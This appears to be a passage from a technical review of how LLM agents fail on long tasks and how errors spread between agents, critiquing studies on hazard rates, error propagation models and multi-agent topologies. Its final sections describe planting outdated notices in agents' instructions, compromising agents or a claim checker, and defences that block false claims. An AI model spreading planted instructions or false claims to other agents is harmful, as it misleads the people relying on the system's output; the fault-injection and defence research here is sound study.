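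Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists while asking for the same 24 results lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens. Asking for more results from lists of the same length had little effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the gap, and asking for more results also seemed to lower accuracy. Since longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write more, Zhao could not tell whether the model had trouble finding the right entry or made mistakes in a longer chain of reasoning.

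In the same runs, risk built up faster in the second half of the task than in the first for at least some problems, though not necessarily most. If the hazard rate had been constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the share of fully correct runs was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than this. For gpt-oss-20b, the equivalent shortfall over 96 steps was 13 points. This comparison does not depend on the prefix assumption, because both figures come from runs of the same length.

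Reasoning therefore did not protect these models as it had those of Sinha and colleagues. One difference is that Zhao's models worked through the whole chain in a single answer, with all their earlier reasoning still in view, while the software in the running-sum task removed old reasoning at every turn. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and posed steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate returned to that of a short task. But this restart both shortened the lists and removed the earlier reasoning, so it does not separate the effects of the two changes. In practice, someone would also have to verify the intermediate result.

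The experiments show that engineers cannot estimate p for a long job by measuring how often an agent completes the first stage of a short one, because the success rate for that same stage can differ between the two.

Zhao also applied the method of repeated runs to two public releases of METR's data, covering 33 and 20 models. None of the main analyses found a hazard rate that clearly falls within tasks. Among the strongest models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the analyses suggested that the rate rises for all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, this result held for only three of the five and none of the ten.

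Even the stronger version depends on the prefix assumption, which failed on the artificial tasks in a way that would make a constant hazard rate look like a rising one. METR's data are therefore compatible with agents that become less reliable as they work, and also with agents whose reliability is steady but whose longer tasks are harder from the start. The evidence that Ord took for a declining hazard rate supports neither a decline nor a rise.

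### Step counts and a puzzling set of projections

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that errors become more likely as a task goes on, based on a larger set of artificial tasks. The paper tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several small open models, and even the stronger ones are well behind current agents. The models kept account balances, tracked a variable, edited a string or followed a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time. On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models always succeeded when the target was two links away, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it was sixteen links away.

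In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, but does not specify how steps were scored. The paper describes errors as persisting once they occur. If a step counts as correct only when the balance or string is right at that point, one early error makes every later step wrong. An agent that made a fresh error at 2% of steps and never recovered would average about 90% accuracy in the first ten of thirty steps and 60% in the last ten, even though its hazard rate stayed at 2%. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update on its own, regardless of whether the total it started from was correct.

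The results on the hidden chain give a better reason to suspect that risk grows. Qwen2.5-72B found targets eight links away 87% of the time. If the risk of error per link were constant, it would have found targets sixteen links away about 76% of the time, but it found them only 13% of the time. The data are noisy, though, as Qwen2.5-7B did better at sixteen links than at four.

Mittal's projections for other benchmarks deserve little weight. The paper gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and uses the geometric law to project success rates of 0.42 on tasks of eight steps and 0.24 on tasks of a hundred. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. No constant rate would give both projections, since 0.42 over eight steps requires about 0.90 per step, while 0.24 over a hundred requires nearly 0.99. Mittal may have averaged separate projections for different models and tasks,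 in which case the result would not describe any single agent. Like the pooled failure rate in the table, such an average would decline slowly, because the weak combinations soon drop to zero and the strong ones then account for nearly all of it.

### When a shorter context helps

Developers often delete or summarise old messages to save money and keep an agent's attention on the current step. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B kept going for longer on the running-sum task when it saw only the most recent turns, and that it did better the fewer turns it saw. Mittal found the opposite. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with a shortened one.

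The two results are compatible, because the tasks need different information. In the running-sum task, the model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word. Older turns can only do harm, since they take up space and may contain mistakes that the model imitates. Mittal's models had to keep track of several balances, or of a variable amid distracting assignments. Mittal passed some of the current state forward, but suggests that the agents could no longer rely on their earlier reasoning once the older messages were removed. An agent with no record of how it reached a balance is also unlikely to notice that the balance is wrong.

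The searcher in the report-writing system can safely drop a page on Polish heat-pump sales from its context once the figure is in its notes. But if it also loses the client's requirement to cover only air-to-water pumps, every later figure may be wrong. A fixed rule that keeps only the last ten messages would not distinguish between the page and the requirement.

Giving agents a place to write notes does not always solve the problem. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open-weight models a scratchpad whose contents appeared in every later prompt. On long tasks, six of the models completed less of the work with the scratchpad than without it, and none clearly benefited. They suggest that writing the notes used up steps and that the growing scratchpad filled the context. They tested only this simple design, so a memory that stored less, or discarded old notes, might do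 better.

### Whether long tasks fail in a different way

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that as tasks get longer, agents make different kinds of mistakes, not just more of the same ones. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, in operating systems, on databases and in a robot simulator. A language model then assigned each failed run to one of seven categories, such as planning errors, misread instructions and forgotten constraints.

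In the robot simulator, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41% at the next length tested, then to 26% and 7%. Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail, but that alone can hardly explain the drop. It would take about twelve independent subtasks, each completed 93% of the time, to bring the success rate down to 41%, and the robot examples in the paper combine only two or three. Testing the subtasks separately would not have predicted such a drop. The robot figures come from few runs and vary a good deal, but the drop is large enough to suggest that combining subtasks made each of them harder.

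The evidence that the kind of failure changes as tasks grow is weaker. Wang and colleagues state that planning and memory failures come to dominate, but their breakdowns by model and by domain pool tasks of all lengths, so they cannot show such a shift. The breakdowns do show how much the mix of failures depends on the model. Planning errors were the most common category for both models, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Memory limits accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2% of Claude's, while Claude more often failed to notice or handle changes in its environment.

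The automated judge rarely assigned the category for compounding mistakes, which appears only in the operating-system tasks, at 0.1% of failures. Errors may still have compounded more often than this, because each label is meant to identify the immediate cause at the point where a run went wrong. A bad plan that ruined fifty later steps would therefore count as a planning error. The labels are also imperfect. On 40 failed runs, the automated judge agreed well with one human expert, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed less well with each other, at 0.61, which suggests that the categories are hard to tell apart.

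Khanal and colleagues looked for a more dramatic change, which they call a meltdown. In a meltdown, an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. Their study covers 23,392 runs on 396 tasks that take people anywhere from under five minutes to two hours or more. Average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. To detect meltdowns automatically, they measured the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which is high when the calls are spread over many tools and zero when they all go to one. They counted a run as a meltdown if the entropy rose and passed 1.711 bits.

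On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of runs by this measure and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while the other eight models stayed at 4% or below. Yet these two models also completed the largest share of the work. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and explain that strong models try ambitious, elaborate strategies, which sometimes become unmanageable.

A simpler explanation is that the measure does not detect meltdowns. Five calls can pass 1.711 bits only if they use at least four different tools. A competent agent could qualify by listing a folder, reading two files, correcting one and running the tests. An agent stuck calling one tool repeatedly would have an entropy of zero and never qualify. The software also stopped any run in which the agent made the same call three times within six steps, which cut short the most obvious loops. The rates may therefore reflect how many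 tools a model uses more than how often it melts down.

The study's claim that success declines faster than it would at a constant error rate is also doubtful. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks and 22% of long ones. Khanal and colleagues assume that long tasks have about four times as many steps, in which case a constant error rate would give 33% success on long tasks. If long tasks had between five and six times as many steps, a constant rate would give the observed 22%. A larger ratio is quite possible, since people need 30 to 120 minutes for the long tasks and at most five for the short ones.

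The number of steps an agent needs is not proportional to the time a task takes people. Some documents that take people 45 to 60 minutes to process need only four to eight tool calls from an agent. As tasks got longer, partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks, a difference that human completion time alone would not have predicted.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes kinds of failure by whether a model makes the same mistake each time. It treats total error as the sum of bias squared and variance. If a model picks the same wrong option every time it answers a multiple-choice question, the error is all bias, but if its choice changes between attempts, much of the error is variance. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It likens failures dominated by bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal,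 and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

For example, if a searcher always mistakes units sold for sales in euros, an engineer can find this bias by repeating the test and correct it with one instruction. A searcher that reports a different market size each time has no single mistake to correct. If most failures on long tasks were of this second kind, an engineer who studied one failed run would learn little about the next.

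The paper examines how the share of error due to variance, which it calls error-incoherence, changes with model intelligence and task complexity. In its synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. But because error-incoherence is a proportion, it can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. For example, if total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%, variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04.

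Scoring repeated runs only as success or failure cannot distinguish bias from variance. GPT-5 failed some long tasks in every one of METR's runs, but even these failures may not reflect bias, because an agent can fail the same task in a different way each time.

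## How one agent's error reaches the final answer

An agent in a multi-agent system may pass its mistakes on to others. When the searcher in the report-writing system gives the analyst a wrong figure, the forecast can be wrong even if the analyst calculates everything correctly. How much of an error reaches the client depends on which agents receive it and what each one does with it. Both factors are easiest to study in workflows where output only moves forward to a final answer, because agents that keep replying to one another can also send an error back to where it started.

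### What a receiving agent does with a wrong message

Suppose Europeans bought 2 million heat pumps last year and the searcher reports 3 million. The analyst may adopt the figure and pass it on. It may amplify the error by treating the jump in sales as a trend and projecting it to 2030, producing a whole table of wrong numbers. It may weaken the error by writing that sales were between 2 and 3 million. Or it may correct the figure, if it has another source to check it against.

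In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues measured how often language models do each of these things. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the original request and everything the earlier models had written, then wrote its own version. The team split every version into single factual claims and matched each claim with the most similar one in the next version. They scored the claims for hallucination, meaning content that sounds plausible but lacks factual support.

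| What happened to the claim | First to second model | Second to third model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Kept as it was | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Turned into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The models amplified few errors and corrected or weakened more than half. Still, 54% of the false claims in the first handover and 45% of those in the second survived in some form (unchanged, weakened, amplified or transformed). If these rates applied equally to every false claim, about a quarter of the first model's errors would remain in the third model's text.

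The average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 for the first model to 0.27 for the third. Factual accuracy fell too, from 0.79 to 0.77, probably because the later models also removed or distorted some true claims. A single model working from retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-model chain but had a higher hallucination score.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from passing the text along. LLaMA-3's average score matches the third position's average to six digits, and GPT-5.3's matches the first position's, so GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first and LLaMA-3 third. The later texts may therefore have been better because a different model wrote them. In a further test, Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last and 0.42 when it wrote first, so it did better when revising other models' work.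 But chains that ended with LLaMA-3 scored lower still, at about 0.27, so the choice of the last model also matters.

The topics probably also made errors easier to correct than in the report-writing system. A model trained on many texts about photosynthesis can recognise a false statement about it, but the analyst has no such knowledge of last year's heat-pump sales. It has little reason to doubt the searcher's figure unless it can open the sources or finds that the figure conflicts with another one.

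### Who receives the message

The topology determines which agents can correct an error and which can be misled by it. If the report-writing system runs in a line, an error by the planner passes through four other agents before it reaches the client, while an error by the writer passes through only the reviewer. The planner's error has more chances to be corrected, but more work depends on it. For example, if the planner names the wrong country, the searcher may have collected forty accurate figures for that country by the time the error reaches the reviewer.

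Suppose the system instead sends the searcher's notes to both the analyst and the writer. The writer can check the analyst's forecast against the original notes and catch a mistake in the calculation. But if the notes themselves are wrong, the writer receives the same wrong figure from both agents, which may look like confirmation. An orchestrator receives all the results and may detect that two of them conflict, but its own mistakes can reach every agent.

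*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of connecting agents by introducing mistakes into individual agents' responses, a form of fault injection. The tests covered six multi-agent systems and four kinds of task. In some systems, work moved in one direction, from A to B to C. In others, neighbouring agents exchanged messages both ways. In hierarchical systems, A instructed B and C, which then discussed the work with each other. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two groups.

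The hierarchical arrangement has a plausible advantage, since two agents with the same instructions can check each other's work. However, the experiment compared only six systems across three topologies, and the systems also differed in their prompts and agent roles. It is therefore better evidence that resilience varies widely between systems than that topology alone causes the variation.

Huang and colleagues also let every agent challenge what the others wrote, and added an Inspector agent that reviewed and corrected messages. These two defences recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that the faulty agents had made. That is the best case, but it suggests that where a check takes place matters. An Inspector can stop the wrong sales figure before it reaches the analyst, while the reviewer at the end sees it only after the analyst and the writer have used it in a forecast and a chapter.

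### Predicting propagation from each agent's response

Results for a whole system do not show how an error reached the final answer. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent responds to a wrong input and combined the measurements to predict how much the final answer would change. They call their model REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

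REPA has the system answer each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, with everything else kept the same. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent's input and output and scores how much they differ, from 0 to 1. It scores this **discrepancy** separately for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. The normal run doesn't have to be correct, because the scores are meant to capture only what the planted error changed.

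For each agent, Yu and colleagues then estimate two maps, which are tables of weights. The **input-assembly map**, A, gives the discrepancy in what the agent reads, based on the discrepancies in outside material and earlier agents' messages. The **response map**, M, gives the discrepancy in what the agent writes, based on the discrepancy in what it reads. If f lists all the discrepancies arriving at the agent, the discrepancy is Af in its input and MAf in its output.

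With four scores, the response map is a four-by-four table, so it can represent one kind of error turning into another. Suppose the analyst's input has a factual discrepancy of 0.5, and the analyst's response map has a weight of 0.8 from factual errors to factual errors and 0.2 from factual errors to hallucination. The analyst's output then has a factual discrepancy of 0.4 and a hallucination discrepancy of 0.1. The hallucination might be a government subsidy that the analyst invented to explain the jump in sales.

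Yu and colleagues fit the weights by regression on one set of questions and make predictions for another. To predict the effect of a planted error, they apply the first agent's maps to it, pass the predicted output to the next agent, and continue in the order the agents run. They need to measure the discrepancy only where the error enters. If the workflow has a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds, REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate agent.

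Along a single path, the weights multiply, and where several paths meet, their contributions add up. Suppose that every agent passes on 0.8 of any error it reads. A chain of three agents then passes on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the original error, or about 0.51. If two of the agents instead read the same faulty source and both report to the third, the third reads 1.6 times the original error and passes on 0.8 of that, or 1.28 times the original. The error now grows instead of shrinking, although the agents are the same.

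The result of 1.28 assumes that the effects of the two messages add up in full. If both contain the same wrong figure, the second may add little to the third agent's error. With an assembly weight of 0.5 for each message, the third agent would receive a total of 0.8 and pass on 0.64. Measuring how inputs combine is therefore as important as measuring how each agent responds. Simple addition also fails for large errors, because the observer's scores cannot exceed 1.

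### How good the predictions are

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. The questions came from the HotpotQA benchmark and require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For each combination of workflow, planted error and place of entry, they compared the change REPA predicted in the final answer with the change they measured. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated. A regression directly from the planted error to the final answer, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.58 for one model and less for the other two.

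REPA ranked the effects well but predicted their size only slightly better than direct regression. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten sets of questions on different subjects, the correlation averaged 0.81, but the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. An engineer could use REPA to find which of several arrangements is most sensitive to an error, but not to learn how sensitive it is.

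REPA's advantage in ranking also needs some qualification. Yu and colleagues fitted each direct regression to a mix of runs in which the planted error reached every agent and runs in which it reached only one. REPA was given information about which case it was predicting, but the regression was not. This made a large difference, so a separate regression for each case would have been a fairer comparison. The observer that scored these runs could also see a label describing the planted error, although it was instructed to ignore the label.

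REPA comes close to computing a system's behaviour from its parts, but does not quite do so, because Yu and colleagues estimated each agent's maps within the same workflow whose behaviour they then predicted. A map for the analyst, for example, describes how the analyst responds to messages from that workflow's searcher. The results show that such measurements carry over to new questions, but not that an engineer could measure five agents separately, connect them and predict how the system would behave.

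REPA also does not predict how often a system fails. The final score measures how much an answer changes, but a heavily reworded answer can still be right and a change of one digit can make it wrong. The model also predicts no discrepancy unless someone has planted an error, so it leaves out the mistakes that agents make on their own. To estimate a failure rate, an engineer would need to know how often each agent makes such mistakes and which changes make the answer wrong.

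A related calculation can help decide which agent to repair. It takes the decline in each agent's work, subtracts the part that the decline of earlier agents explains, and selects the agent with the most left over. Yu and colleagues tried this after disabling some of the agents, which lowered accuracy from 0.32 to about 0.17. Restoring the instructions of one agent selected in this way raised it to about 0.31. However, an analyst that has confused two years would be harder to find than these disabled agents, which produced only a notice that no answer was available.

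### A bad input for one agent or for all

Yu and colleagues also measured how planted factual errors affect accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. When they gave the altered text to every agent that read the shared input, average accuracy over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave it to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

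If only one agent has the altered text, the others can catch the error. Suppose the client asks for 2024 figures, but the searcher's copy of the request has 2014. The writer, who has the correct request, can see that the searcher's figures are for the wrong year. But if the client typed 2014 by mistake, every agent has the wrong year, and the reviewer will find that the report matches the request. Agents can also make the same mistake without a faulty input, for instance because they run on the same model.

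Part of the difference arises because altering every agent's input introduces more wrong text than altering one agent's. A single bad input caused only a small loss in these workflows, where the other agents still had the original text, but it may cause a larger one in other systems. In a strict pipeline where only the searcher sees the web pages, no other agent has the right figure, so an error there could do as much damage as an error in a shared input.

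Using a better model did not prevent the loss. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest of the three models, was the most accurate in every configuration before Yu and colleagues planted an error, but its accuracy in the multi-agent workflows fell by 21 to 33 points when all agents received the altered text. The size of the loss also depended heavily on the workflow. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in a mesh of agents, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in a workflow with feedback. A developer who compared these two workflows on clean inputs would have chosen the mesh, even though it was much less accurate once the input contained an error.

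### What the 17-fold figure measures

Kim and colleagues reported a much larger effect of topology. They tested 260 configurations, covering single agents and four kinds of team, on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to their paper, teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while teams with an orchestrator limit this to 4.4-fold. Readers could naturally take the first figure to mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

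That cannot be right, because single agents failed in 53.4% of cases, so even a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.87 times as often (1/0.534). The paper's success rates give the actual ratios.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
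| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The independent teams failed about 18% more often than single agents, and the other teams failed about as often as single agents. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from analyzing the tokens in the execution traces. Such a measure could rise when an agent repeats a wrong number many times in its working, even if the final answer is no worse.

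The misreading is understandable, because an earlier version of the paper, with 180 configurations, defined error amplification as the ratio of the failure probabilities. The later version separates the trace-level measure from the task-level one. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, still describes the two figures as ratios of that kind, but warns against using them as literal estimates in a simple model.

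A 17-fold increase would be implausible even under Banu's own pessimistic model, in which workers are arranged in series and the team fails if any one of them does. A team of n workers can then fail at most n times as often as one worker. With three workers that each make an error 10% of the time, the team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the failure rate drops to 14.3%. Kim and colleagues mostly used teams of three or four agents, for which the model allows at most a threefold or fourfold increase.

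The trace-level measure also had no significant association with performance in a regression on all 260 configurations (p = 0.66). The regression could hardly have isolated the measure's effect, because each arrangement has the same value for every model and benchmark. In a regression on the earlier 180 configurations, error amplification appeared to do more harm in tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but the estimate changed sign and was no longer significant when two more benchmarks were added (p = 0.33). Amplification did appear to do more harm where single agents performed well (p = 0.022), but this result was not significant after correction for the number of predictors tested.

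The differences were smaller on another measure in the same paper. Compared with single agents, teams whose members communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Orchestrators were particularly good at keeping agents from overlooking information they had already established, which happened at rates of 16% to 25% in the baseline but 8% in centralized teams. Coordination failures, including misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

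The independent teams also combined their agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so two correct agents could not overrule a third that was wrong. Their poor results therefore do not show that agents working separately are unreliable in general, or that they would fail as often with a vote like the one Tunctürk and colleagues used.

### Where teams gained and lost

Kim and colleagues found much larger differences between kinds of task. On Finance-Agent, a benchmark of financial analysts' work, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralized teams 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, where agents plan how to make items in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and independent teams 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Every other kind of team also did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, by 39% to 50%.

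The paper attributes this to whether the work can be divided. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and neither needs the other's result. In PlanCraft, each action changes the materials available for the next, so an agent planning the third step has to know exactly what happened in the first two, and another agent's summary may leave that out.

Errors passing between agents cannot explain the largest loss, because independent agents send each other no messages. Teams and single agents had the same total token budget, so each team member had fewer tokens to reason with. It may also have been impossible to combine the agents' separate plans into a working one. In finance, even independent teams did 57% better than single agents, although no member checked another's work. Much of the variation between teams therefore seems to come from how they divide the task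 and the budget, and comparing success rates alone cannot separate this effect from that of errors spreading between agents.

Teams made less difference on the benchmarks for web browsing and office tasks, except that independent teams did 35% worse in browsing. Decentralized teams did best on both, with gains of 9.2% and 5.7%. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents help less once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and this finding held up best in their statistical checks. The browsing results suggest that a low single-agent success rate is not enough for a large gain, since single agents succeeded there only 32% of the time.

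Kim and colleagues also tried to predict performance from properties of the model, the task and the team. Their regression explained 37% of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it. It selected the best arrangement for 87% of these, but did not predict success rates well on a benchmark left out of the fitting data. Its inputs include how much the agents' work overlaps and how many extra tokens they use to coordinate, which an engineer can only measure by running the team.

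## How errors and malicious instructions spread through networks of agents

In the one-pass workflows that REPA describes, an error can mislead each agent only once on its way to the client. When agents reply to one another or write to a shared memory, the same error can mislead an agent repeatedly. Suppose the searcher again notes sales of 3 million heat pumps instead of 2 million, and the analyst copies the figure into a shared file. The searcher finds a better source and corrects its own note, but in the next round it reads 3 million in the analyst's file and changes the note back.

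Memory can also carry errors from one task to the next. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an old error that only influences what an agent does from one that the agent writes into a new memory entry. Once the agent has written the error into a new entry, deleting the original entry no longer removes the error.

### When an error sustains itself

A simple model of contagion gives a condition for this. Suppose that in each round, an agent that holds a false claim convinces each agent that reads its messages with probability b, and drops the claim with probability c. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the claim, and let A be a matrix in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise. In the next round, the probability for agent i is

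(1 − c)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − bAᵢⱼsⱼ)].

The first term is the probability that an agent held the claim and kept it. In the second term, the product is the probability that no other agent convinces an agent that did not hold it. While few agents hold the claim, two will rarely convince a third at once, so each round changes the list of probabilities s to roughly [(1 − c)I + bA]s, where I is the identity matrix. Over many rounds, the probabilities grow or shrink by a factor of about 1 − c + bλ per round, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. The claim therefore spreads at first if bλ is greater than c, and dies out if bλ is smaller.

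The eigenvalue λ is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each step. If every agent reads k others, λ is k. With one hub and five workers, a message can go from the hub to any worker and back. That makes five routes in two steps, so λ is √5. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so λ is zero. The table shows six agents with b = 0.1 and c = 0.3.

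| Topology | λ | bλ | Change per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 5 | 0.5 | × 1.2 | Grows |
| Hub and five workers | 2.24 | 0.22 | × 0.92 | Dies out |
| Ring | 2 | 0.2 | × 0.9 | Dies out |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | × 0.7 | Passes through once |

The agents are the same in every row, so an engineer who had tested them one at a time would also need to know the topology to tell whether an error would spread. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Kephart and White found a threshold of this kind for computer viruses, set by the rates of contact and cure.

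The threshold describes averages. In the fully connected team, the first agent drops the claim before convincing anyone about 30% of the time. If the claim takes hold, its spread eventually levels off, and in this model each agent then holds it about 36% of the time. A value below the threshold doesn't make the client safe either. If b were 0.9 in a one-way chain of six agents, a claim from the first would still reach the last 59% of the time.

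### How far errors spread in existing frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived this threshold in *From Spark to Fire* and measured how errors spread in six common multi-agent frameworks. They planted an outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some where an agent was assigned to review the work. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In systems with a hub, it spread to all the workers at once after the hub adopted it. Where agents broadcast to everyone, it had reached almost all of them by the third message step.

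Xie and colleagues fitted the model to such runs and estimated the chance of correction, c, at between 0 and 2.5% per round, which is low enough to put almost any loop above the threshold. The fitted b ranged from 0.37 in a decentralized network to 0.92 in a chain. If b depended only on the agents, it should have been similar in both, so an engineer probably could not measure it in one topology and use it to predict how errors spread in another. The chain ended with about 92% of its agents relying on the error, although λ is zero for any chain whose messages run strictly one way.

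Where an error enters matters as much as the topology. In the two frameworks with a hub, an error that began at the hub reached every agent, while one that began at a worker reached 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI.

However, these high figures depend on the notice's privileged position in an agent's instructions. When the team inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final product, except on rule-following tasks in MetaGPT, where it did in 47% of runs. The effect of an ordinary error by another agent is probably somewhere in between, since agents give more weight to each other's messages than to a stray remark, but less than to their own instructions.

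Xie and colleagues also conclude that errors become harder to reverse as work proceeds. The number of polluted rounds, which counts the erroneous material produced before a correction, rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step two to 3.9 when it came at step six. But this number would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

### Blocking claims between agents

The same team built a safeguard that intercepts messages without changing who talks to whom. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence and a request to rewrite. Depending on how much the operator is willing to spend, it either checks the remaining claims against a knowledge base or forwards them labeled as uncertain.

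In tests with planted claims, the setting that used the fewest tokens kept the claim out of the final product in 89% of runs on average, and the strictest setting did so in 94%. Asking agents to review their own messages before sending them did so in only 32%. Some individual results were well below these averages, such as 58% for the low-token setting in LangGraph when the claim looked like official policy. The strictest setting used nearly three times as many tokens per safely completed task as the low-token setting. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, and a less thorough one would presumably catch fewer errors.

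Blocking was essential. Without that step, the system still looked for false claims and used many tokens, but the planted claim was absent from the final product in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% when there was no safeguard. In the report-writing system, flagging the sales figure as doubtful would do little good if the analyst kept using it.

### Collective hallucination

Agents can also convince each other of a false claim that nobody planted. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) studied this with six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading each other's answers after each round. When all the agents worked normally, the share of false claims fell slightly from the first round to the last. Compromising one or two agents made it grow, and corrupting the component that checks claims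 made it grow most, from 8.9% to 16.4%. A corrupted checker stops correcting errors and also gives agents a reason to believe them, which amounts to lowering c and raising b together.

Jamshidi also calculated a reproduction number, the average number of further adoptions that one false claim causes. In the simple model this is bλ/c, and a claim spreads if the number exceeds 1. With compromised agents, it was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 when all agents were connected and 1.21 in a network with hubs. The simple model would not give the network with hubs the highest number, because no network of six agents has a larger eigenvalue than the fully connected one. Jamshidi's formula adds a bonus for influential positions, so the extra danger of hubs may result partly from that assumption. In the ring, false claims grew by 18% over the five rounds although the reproduction number was below 1, possibly because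 the compromised agent kept adding new ones.

Errors can grow during a discussion without the discussion doing harm overall. The undefended team made false claims at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 13.1% for a single agent. A defence that checked claims, reduced the influence of unreliable agents and temporarily excluded the worst ones lowered the team's rate to 7.2%.

### Networks that cannot be both reliable and resistant

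Removing links slows contagion, but it also deprives agents of other opinions that might correct them. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can have enough links to be accurate without having so many that errors spread. In its model, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, which are all independent and equally likely to be right. An accuracy target therefore sets a minimum number of links per agent, k. An agent that asserts a false claim exposes each neighbour to it τ times on average before correcting itself, and an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability q. The reproduction number is at least qτk. If that product is 1 or more, no network can meet the accuracy target and still keep errors from spreading.

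For example, if 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and the vote must be 90% accurate, every agent needs at least 16 neighbours. With τ at 0.12 and a one-in-three chance that an agent adopts a false claim, a network in which every agent has between 16 and 24 neighbours is both accurate and resistant to false claims. If agents adopt two in three false claims, the reproduction number is 1.28 even with 16 neighbours. No arrangement of the agents then meets both requirements, though making them more sceptical would help.

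The trade-off depends on whether adding a link weakens the existing ones. Niu and colleagues also show that if each agent has a fixed total influence, divided among its readers, the threshold is the same for every topology. In the earlier example, suppose an agent's chances of convincing its readers always add up to 0.5. It convinces each of five readers with probability 0.1, or each of two with probability 0.25, and bλ is 0.5 either way. A ring would then be no safer than a fully connected team against the start of an outbreak.

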